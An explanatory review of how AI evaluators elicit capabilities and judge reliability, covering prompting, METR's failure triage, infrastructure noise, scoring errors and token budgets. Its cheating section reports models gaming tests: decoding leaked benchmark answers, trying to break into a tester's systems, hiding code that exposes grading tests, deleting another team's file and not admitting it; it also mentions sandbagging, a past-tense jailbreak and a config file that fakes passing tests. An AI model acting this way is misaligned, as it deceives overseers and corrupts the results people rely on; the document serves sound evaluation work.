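# Capability Elicitation and Reliability: Testing What a General-Purpose AI System Can Do and What It Will Do in Use

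## What a test score can and cannot show

Capability elicitation means getting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, more computation or further training. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs over repeated runs and ordinary changes of conditions. Anyone who tests a model before release has to deal with both, because a test can miss abilities that more effort would have brought out, or make the model look more reliable than it is in real use.

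The problem is most acute for general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do so many kinds of task that nobody can list all their uses before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model (GPT-5, for example) from the system that a developer builds around it (ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and other components). A test result for one may not hold for the other. The report also notes that companies and governments base high-stakes release decisions partly on such tests. Governments increasingly run their own tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that 11 jurisdictions have followed the example of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023.

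A capability here means something a model can do under some realistic set of conditions, whether or not it does so by default. For example, a model that fails a programming task when it must answer in one go may complete it when it can run its code and read the error messages. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do under conditions that draw out more of its ability.

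### Success and failure as evidence

Suppose a model, with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt. Language models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random, so *p* often lies between 0 and 1. One success shows that *p* is above zero, so the model can do the task, but it does not show that the model will do it again. At *p* = 0.3, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 97%, while the chance of ten successes is about six in a million.

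A single failure shows only that the success rate, *p*, is below 1. Even a hundred failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 3%, since a model with that rate would fail all hundred attempts about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). *p* also depends on the prompt and the settings as well as on the model, so a model that failed a hundred times might still succeed with a better prompt.

Successes need checking too, because blind guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time, and a model may have seen the question and its answer during training (data contamination). *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against concluding from one failed item that a capability is missing, because unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads the answers may have caused the failure. Failures of this sort that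 have an easy, general fix are called spurious failures, and they are weak evidence about the model's underlying ability.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the same reasoning to classify tasks by their probability of success. Some tasks have a probability of practically zero, while others exceed a threshold δ, above which the paper treats them as reliably solvable. Tasks in between have high variance, and a correct answer may be a lucky guess. The right value of δ depends on the use. A success rate of one half may be enough for suggesting proofs that a computer then checks, but far too low for calculating drug doses.

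### The step-by-step result

A model can score poorly on a test even when it has the ability being tested. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave school arithmetic word problems to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. In the baseline condition, the prompt contained the question and a cue for the answer. In the other condition, the researchers added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then fed that reasoning back with a request for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of problems that need several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K set.

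The model was the same in both conditions, and luck does not explain the difference, because the researchers had the model take the most probable next piece of text every time, which makes the output deterministic. Accuracy on MultiArith depended heavily on the wording, ranging from 9.3% to 78.7% across 16 phrasings. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly below the baseline.

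The same model scored higher still, 93.0% rather than 78.7%, when the prompt included eight worked examples that showed their reasoning. A tester who tried only the step-by-step prompt would therefore still have underestimated the model. That prompt also slightly lowered the score on a test of common sense, and it was ineffective on small models, which presumably had little multi-step arithmetic ability to elicit.

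Telling a model to think step by step now matters less, because developers have since trained "reasoning" models to work through intermediate steps without being asked. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that step-by-step prompting helps mainly with mathematics and logic. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. Two of the three reasoning models scored about 3% higher on average when told to think step by step, and the third scored about 3% lower.

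Among the older, non-reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest average gain, 13.5%, when prompted to reason instead of answering immediately. But the share of questions it answered correctly all 25 times fell, as it did for some other models. The extra reasoning led to correct answers on some hard questions and occasional errors on easy ones. A prompt that brings out more ability can therefore also make a model less reliable, and a tester who looks only at the average will miss this.

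### Competence and performance

Two years before the 2022 result, the writer Gwern Branwen had stated the principle behind it after weeks of experiments with GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." (Sampling means drawing outputs from the model.) He had written this by July 2020, when a commenter quoted it in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the forum MetaFilter. Gwern had repeatedly seen people publish a "failure" of GPT-3 that disappeared with a better prompt, more examples or other sampling settings. In OpenAI's own paper, GPT-3 scored below chance on a benchmark about the meanings of words in context, but better prompting raised its score above 70%. Gwern compared a careless test of a model to an IQ test given to a child who dislikes the examiner, since the child could very easily do badly but would be unlikely to do well by accident.

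Gwern concluded that a model has a capability if any prompt elicits it. Taken literally, that standard is too generous, since a prompt can contain the solution, and a person who picks the best of many outputs contributes judgement that the model may lack. The definition of capability above therefore refers to realistic conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a capability as present only if performance, averaged over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. A model can meet the first standard and fail the second. The 16 phrasings that Kojima and colleagues tried averaged 44.5%, a little over half the best one's score.

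Psychologists and linguists have worked with a similar distinction for much longer. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces it to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a creature or machine knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to express that knowledge. Infants, for example, know something about gravity, but their poor motor control hides this when they drop their toys. When researchers showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

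Firestone's other case, in which the failure persisted, is just as useful. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. His failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak, because the researchers had removed the most obvious alternative explanation. Similarly, an AI model's failure on a test is stronger evidence of a missing ability when the testers have ruled out more of the alternatives. The analogy is limited because competence is a claim about what is inside the creature, whereas an evaluator can usually set that question aside and ask what a model does under stated conditions.

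### Ceiling, floor and rate

Evaluators draw three different claims from tests, and much confusion comes from supporting one with evidence for another.

A ceiling claim holds that a model cannot do something even with effort, for instance that it cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The appropriate test is the strongest attempt possible, with good prompts, suitable tools, many tries and perhaps further training. One verified success refutes the claim, while failures after serious effort support it but never prove it. Missing an ability is the more serious error, because the developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs, whereas a false alarm leads to delay and unnecessary restrictions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out help of this kind to novices, although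 the companies had not shown that the models were dangerous. Ceiling claims can also become outdated, because the performance of reasoning models depends partly on how much computation they may use on an answer, and a limit found with one amount may not hold with a larger one.

A floor claim is that the model does something dependably. Extraordinary effort by the tester makes a test of this claim less valid, since ordinary users will not make that effort. The tester needs to run the model repeatedly under ordinary prompts and disturbances, pay attention to the bad cases, and use a stricter measure than the average, such as pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. To show with 95% confidence that a success rate exceeds 99%, a tester needs about 299 successes in a row. The harmful error is to credit a model with reliability it lacks, as when a hospital relies on a model that performed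 well in a demonstration.

The length of software task an AI system can complete depends heavily on the required success rate. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems of 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person just over two hours, but four times out of five only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Such figures date quickly, because they also report that the task length at the higher success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months for six years. Even when the figure is current, a buyer who needs to know what a system will do reliably should ask which success rate it assumes.

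A rate claim states how often a model does something in use, such as inventing a citation or giving unsafe advice. Estimating that rate requires a sample that resembles real use in its mix of users, requests and conversation lengths. Results from only the best or worst prompt don't help much. The 44.5% average over Kojima's phrasings is not such a rate either, because it includes phrasings that hardly anyone would use, such as opening an arithmetic question with "Abrakadabra!". Overestimates and underestimates are both harmful, and tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Something that happens once in 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but a service with ten million conversations a day would produce around a hundred cases daily.

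### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The term is broader than "elicitation gap", which covers only what better elicitation would have shown. In most of their examples, the test makes a model look better than it proves in use. Models can reach correct answers on multiple-choice benchmarks by shortcuts. Models that developers had tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors that included unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. In a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

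Test results can also understate a model's abilities or risks. In experiments, models have performed below their abilities on tests, a behaviour called sandbagging, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness). Red teams, the groups that search a system for weaknesses, often miss faults, particularly when they have little access or time, so finding none does not mean that the risk is low. For biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate the danger. Readers therefore cannot correct test results by raising or lowering every score by a standard amount, because the direction of the likely error depends on the claim and on the testers' methods.

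Some of the gap would remain even with excellent tests, because testers cannot foresee every way people will use a general-purpose system. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

Bengio and colleagues define reliability in the body of the report as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. The glossary adds that it must do so consistently, under the conditions for which it was designed. The addition is important because a system can be consistent and still wrong every time. The failures they list include invented facts, basic errors of reasoning, breakdowns on unfamiliar inputs and misuse of tools. Irrelevant information in a mathematics problem can significantly lower accuracy. They judge that systems became more reliable during 2025, and that invented facts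 in particular became less common, but mistakes remained frequent on complex tasks. Errors are riskier in AI agents, systems that take actions with little supervision, because people have fewer chances to step in before an error does damage. They found no combination of methods that makes systems reliable enough for critical uses, and no way yet to give the quantified assurance that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide.

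## Finding errors caused by the test itself

Evaluators cannot tell from a score alone whether a failure came from the model, the program that ran it, the underlying computer or the task, or whether a pass was genuine. To find out, they have to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model read, wrote and did during each run.

### METR's procedure for failed runs

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a procedure for this in March 2024. METR wrote it with AI agents in mind, though in principle it suits any ability. The procedure aims to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after moderate further elicitation, without making evaluators do all of that work themselves. METR preferred this to testing the model as it stands because thieves or the developer's own staff might modify the model, and users of a popular model will try many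 approaches. A developer might also have tuned the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying abilities.

The evaluators start with a model that has basic training in following instructions and using tools, and they run it in the best scaffold they have (the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act). They use a development set of tasks, which they may study as much as they like, and a test set, which they keep aside for the final score. A prompt adjusted until it works on twenty tasks may work only on those twenty, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a sign that this has happened.

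The evaluators run the model on the development set, find the most important causes of failure and try to remove them. They repeat this until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. How they treat a failure depends on which of three categories it belongs to.

METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy, general fix. In one of its examples, a bug in the agent program cuts off part of the model's instructions. Refusals on ethical grounds also count, because a little further training would probably remove them. So does submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of the token budget left (the amount of text, counted in word pieces, that the model may read and write on one attempt). Evaluators should correct every spurious failure, even on the test set. They can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue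 from that point, or count the run as a success.

A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or struggle to use information it read earlier. Evaluators should make an honest attempt to improve such behaviour on the development set, but they should still count the real failures that remain on the test set.

A trade-off is a failure with an easy fix that might do harm on other tasks. METR's example is an agent that checks each step so carefully that it uses up its token budget before it finishes. An instruction to hurry would help on this task but cause careless mistakes on others. Evaluators may correct trade-offs on the test set, as they would spurious failures, or work on them only on the development set and leave the remaining test failures uncorrected.

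Sorting failures this way takes judgement. METR suggests that a model's bad habit is spurious if an attentive person without expertise in the subject could notice and correct it, and the model mostly errs in the same direction. For example, an agent that always assumes a task is easier than it is may need only one more line in its prompt. But if an agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how much text an approach will take, it is bad at estimating, which METR counts as a real failure. METR treats a browsing tool's inability to display one particular website as a trade-off, though it looks like a bug. Fixing it would help only with that site, and evaluators who made many such fixes would be fitting the agent to the test.

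All these corrections raise the score, which is appropriate for a ceiling claim but not for a floor claim. If an assistant refuses a legitimate request or hands in unchecked work, its user gets a bad result, even if the developer could easily have trained the habit away. Evaluators who want to support both kinds of claim need to keep the corrected and uncorrected scores.

Because the categories leave so much to discretion, METR added checks. An outside reviewer can read the test transcripts and confirm that every failed run has a written explanation and that the rules allow the failure to stand. Evaluators also look for odd patterns. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six runs of the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous, or the agent may sometimes crash. Failures on the easiest tasks suggest poor elicitation. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy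 way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to find one.

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation with this method or tested whether the three categories behave as it expected.

METR has continued to read failed runs in its later evaluations. In late 2025 it estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled humans that long. METR's staff also read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven problematic tasks, which had ambiguous instructions or required tools that the agent lacked. Without those tasks the estimate rose by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. The estimate for the older GPT-5 rose by the same proportion,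 so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR called this procedure highly biased because its staff had looked for broken tasks only among the failed runs. Checking the successful runs as well might have revealed tasks that were too easy to pass.

### How much elicitation added to GPT-4

Also in 2024, METR measured how much ability a tester might miss. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs, science questions with web access and rough numerical estimates. The raw version of GPT-4, trained only to predict text, completed 5% of them. The June 2023 version, which had also gone through OpenAI's post-training (further training to make it an assistant), completed 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These changes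 raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain over 30% was not statistically significant.

The rise from 5% to 30% is evidence that hidden gains can be large. It was comparable to the improvement METR saw when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent, and anyone who tested only the raw model would have missed it. The rise from 30% to 38% is evidence against large hidden gains in a model that its developer has already trained competently as an agent. Most models that reach an outside tester have had such training, so the smaller gain is more relevant to them. It is also less certain, because each score had a margin of error of about 6 points. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points.

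METR gave reasons why its figures might be too high or too low. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and it had included some groups of tasks only after seeing an agent succeed on at least one, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. On the other hand, it could train the model only through OpenAI's limited public service, and it left many obvious techniques untried. Developers may also have done less to improve a model at dangerous tasks than at ordinary ones, leaving outsiders more room to improve it at the dangerous ones. Models have changed so much since 2023 that the experiment's percentages are no guide to the elicitation gap of a current model.

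### Memory limits and crashed runs

The computer that runs the test can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. In Anthropic's runs, as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing system. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a run as soon as it exceeded that amount, whereas the leaderboard's system let runs exceed it for a while.

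To measure the effect, the engineers ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six configurations, from strict enforcement to no limit. System errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points over the whole range.

Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources changed the success rate only within the noise, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources must have let the agent solve tasks it could not solve before. On one statistical task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software, and with tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other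 models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory.

A crash from a momentary peak in memory use is clearly a spurious failure. METR's rules allow evaluators to count such a run as a success, but given these results, that would have overstated this model's ability, so it is better to run the task again. Giving agents far more resources than recommended is closer to a trade-off, because it favours agents that use heavy tools over agents that write lean code. Evaluators have good reason to be generous with resources when they want to find the most a model can do, but when comparing two models they must at least give both the same amount.

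Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the run stops, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. How much resources affect scores depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix reported faults in real software, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

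Sometimes a tester cannot get every task to run. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because it had trouble running the rest. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would solve.

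### Prompts, providers and scoring

Even a simple test leaves evaluators many choices. GPQA Diamond has just 198 multiple-choice science questions, but Epoch found that four widely used programs for running it give the model different instructions and have different default randomness settings, ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and the randomness for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The difference was not statistically significant, since a single score of 77% on 198 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. On agent tasks, the choice of scaffold makes a much larger difference.

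For downloadable models, Epoch found that scores were affected most by which company served the model, meaning which one ran it on its own computers and sold access to it. Epoch sent the same questions to the same models through different companies, and the scores differed for every model it tried. Some companies rejected requests because of traffic limits or returned empty or cut-off answers. Others set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. In one case, the setting for how much the model should reason never reached the company's system, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Epoch deliberately scored errors as failures in this experiment, but in its regular tests it almost always resolves them before reporting a score.

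The companies served new models noticeably worse than established ones, which is a problem because testers want results on new models quickly. The software interface can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test with simulated users, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one.

Faulty scoring can push a model's score below chance. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, and as a result three older models scored between 13% and 15%, although random guessing would earn 25%. A score this far below chance warns that the scoring may be at fault, because a model that guessed every answer would rarely do so badly.

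With so many sources of error, one might expect developers' own scores to be unreliable, or flattering. On GPQA Diamond they mostly agree with independent results. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for example, and Epoch measured 84.5%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. The published score was higher in six cases, but never by more than 2.8 points. (Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company endorsed.)

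This comparison could have detected only large discrepancies. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to be about 4 to 6 points off for the difference to be statistically significant. The comparison also left out earlier models, at least one of which had a larger gap. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often do not publish them. The good agreement on a multiple-choice test is therefore some reassurance about developers' honesty, but it is weak evidence about their scores on agent tasks, where memory limits, tools and scoring software can all affect the result.

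### Memorised answers and wrong answer keys

Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators should have specific evidence, not just unusually good performance, before they dismiss a high score as memorised. Such evidence includes the model quoting an existing solution word for word, writing out a complete working program where even a skilled person would need to experiment and debug, or scoring well despite a poor strategy. METR set this standard because a developer that wants its model to look harmless has a motive to explain successes away. For the same reason, evaluators may alter a task and run it again only if the task or agent program has a clear bug, or if new tests with people show that the task has become much easier.

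An agent with internet access may be able to look up a test's answers even if it has not memorised them. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the realistic setting that the test imitates. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an extreme case. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark, then found the encoded answers online and decoded them.

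When an answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong, and an answer that makes the same mistake as the key is marked right. If the key is wrong for 5 of 100 questions, a perfect model would score 95, and a model that scores 98 must have given at least three of the wrong answers, perhaps because it had seen the key. METR notes in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that the last unsolved tasks on many benchmarks are subtly broken, unfair or mislabelled, so the highest score a model can honestly reach is often below 100%.

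On programming tasks, automatic tests usually replace an answer key, and a model may be able to tamper with them. On SWE-bench, a nine-line configuration file can make the testing software report every test as passed.

### Cheating

Cheating, often called reward hacking, has become a serious problem for evaluators. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which a model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. The rules limit which systems it may attack. Every model in the study sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer it was running on. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods have a large influence on cheating.

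In one case, AISI misconfigured a task and made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system, and this set off a security alert.

How evaluators treat cheating can determine the result. METR scores an otherwise passing run as a failure if the model clearly cheated. This had little effect for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon would have risen from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes if those runs had counted as successes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had in any other public model with the same scaffold. For instance, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it.

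| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

If evaluators count the runs as failures, they assume the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, although it may never have tried. If they count them as successes, they credit the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

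Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore uses a language model to check transcripts automatically, and its staff also review transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes. NIST likewise had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its transcript tool found. Both warn that their tools may miss cases. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways to catch cheating on programming problems and found that a language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, while additional hidden tests improved detection very little.

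The test's instructions can influence how often models cheat. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), teams of AI agents shared a record of their submissions. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Evaluators should therefore make sure that one run cannot read another's files or messages. Otherwise, a single cheat may spread through a batch, and the runs no longer count as independent attempts.

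Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of 20 models on ordinary agent tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences in rank mean little because the individual rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1% with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

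Evaluators cannot subtract these rates from benchmark scores, because Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes actions that would not raise a score on most tests. For example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. But these rates differ so much between models that a poorly guarded benchmark could greatly inflate one model's score and leave another's almost unchanged. To compare models fairly, evaluators need to check every model's passes as well as its failures.

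### An order of checks

It makes sense to look for technical faults before judging the model. For a batch of failed and passed runs, a workable order is:

1. Find the runs that crashed, timed out or ended in an empty or cut-off answer. Repair the cause and run them again.
2. Read a sample of answers by hand, from both passes and failures, and compare them with the scorer's verdicts. Start with any score below chance and any failure on a very easy task.
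3. Check that the answer key is right and that an agent with these tools and this much memory can solve the task. Tasks that every model fails deserve particular suspicion.
4. Run an automatic monitor over all transcripts to look for cheating and memorised answers. Then read the runs that it flags, along with a random sample of the passes that it does not flag.
5. Sort the remaining failures into spurious, real and trade-off. Develop general fixes on the development set, and on the test set correct only what the rules allowed in advance.
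6. Apply the same corrections to every model in the comparison. Keep the original scores, and record how many runs changed at each step and how the result would change if cheating counted differently.

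## Giving the model enough tools and computing effort

A test can run without fault and still understate a model's abilities because the model lacked a useful tool or had to stop too early. Researchers have tried to put a single number on such losses by comparing the improvement from a technique with the improvement from more training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a technique raises a score as much as ten times the training compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is ten. A 2023 estimate put the gains from techniques such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds at five to twenty, a range that AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* repeats.

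The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step and use tools without special prompting, so part of the old gain is already in the default score. In recent experiments, the gain from extra computing effort ranged from almost nothing to dozens of points, depending on the task and the model, so testers have to measure it for each test.

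### How scaffolds and token budgets work

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program called a scaffold to act. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web search. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens, steps, time or money.

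METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe is more complicated. Before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs a simple main loop but can start extra copies of the model to search code or plan.

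Because the model reads the whole conversation again at every step, a run uses up its token budget faster as it goes on. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 100 steps the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 5 million tokens in total. A budget of 2.5 million would stop this run after about 70 steps. Twenty times that budget would allow about 315 steps, which is only four and a half times as many.

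Long runs can also reach the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Context compaction replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary written by the model. This lets the run continue, and each step takes less computation, but the summary may leave out a detail needed later.

Testers can use the same amount of computation for one long attempt or several shorter ones in parallel. A long attempt gives the model time to explore, notice mistakes and recover from them. Each parallel attempt starts from scratch, so a bad early decision spoils only that attempt, but someone has to pick out the successful one. Testers usually avoid that problem by reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

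The scaffold can also let the model continue after it submits an answer. In resubmission without feedback, the scaffold confirms that the answer is saved and prompts the model to refine it or try something else. With oracle feedback, the scaffold also reports whether the answer was correct.

### AISI's study of larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment used six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, released in 2025, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in early 2026. All six are now several releases old.

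The researchers tested these six models on five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, and FrontierMath consists of expert-level mathematics problems. HealthBench scores answers in medical conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert questions from many disciplines, and the researchers removed its multiple-choice questions so that models could not succeed by guessing. Every model used the same ReAct-style scaffold with context compaction. Each model made five runs per task without feedback and five with oracle feedback, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. A second language model ended a run when three answers in a row meant the same thing.

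The other two benchmarks, a set of 71 separate tasks and one long task with 32 steps, came from earlier AISI tests of cyber abilities. Models always received oracle feedback on both.

McFadyen and colleagues describe their budgets as 10 to 1,000 times common defaults. For the two software benchmarks, the increase was much smaller relative to the most generous published limits, which the researchers converted into tokens. The gains in this table are measured from budgets at the upper end of the usual range.

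| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the software benchmarks are reassuring only for testers who already use generous token limits. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of this research, reports that raising the limit from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A tester with a budget near the lower end of the usual range would miss most of that improvement.

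The number of tokens at which scores levelled off varied widely by task. On HealthBench, all six models reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten models that took the 71 cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. On the long cyber task, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

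On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. Every model improved on HLE beyond the usual 64,000 tokens, but five of the six levelled off before 5 million without feedback. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

Newer models benefited more from large budgets on most benchmarks, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and they solved those tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. They saved tokens less consistently. These results are averages, and AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

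Resubmission helped on all five main benchmarks. From the first answer to the best result after repeated answers, success rose by 17.3 points on HLE, by about 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, by 10.4 on Terminal-Bench and by 6.4 on FrontierMath. A larger budget raised HealthBench by only 0.3 points, but that figure is a change in the average score, while the 14-point figure is a change in the share of runs that scored above the median. Extra answers on HealthBench also take few tokens. Models achieved 90% of the gain within three submissions, which probably fitted within the usual budget, and additional tokens after that brought almost nothing.

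Whether to use one long attempt or several shorter ones also depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones at the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any succeeded. The ten attempts raised success from 42% to 61% on HLE and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. They added only about 6 points on Terminal-Bench and 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On these three benchmarks, they did better than the single attempt only at budgets of several million tokens or more. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. A tester who splits a modest budget on such tasks may leave every attempt too short to succeed.

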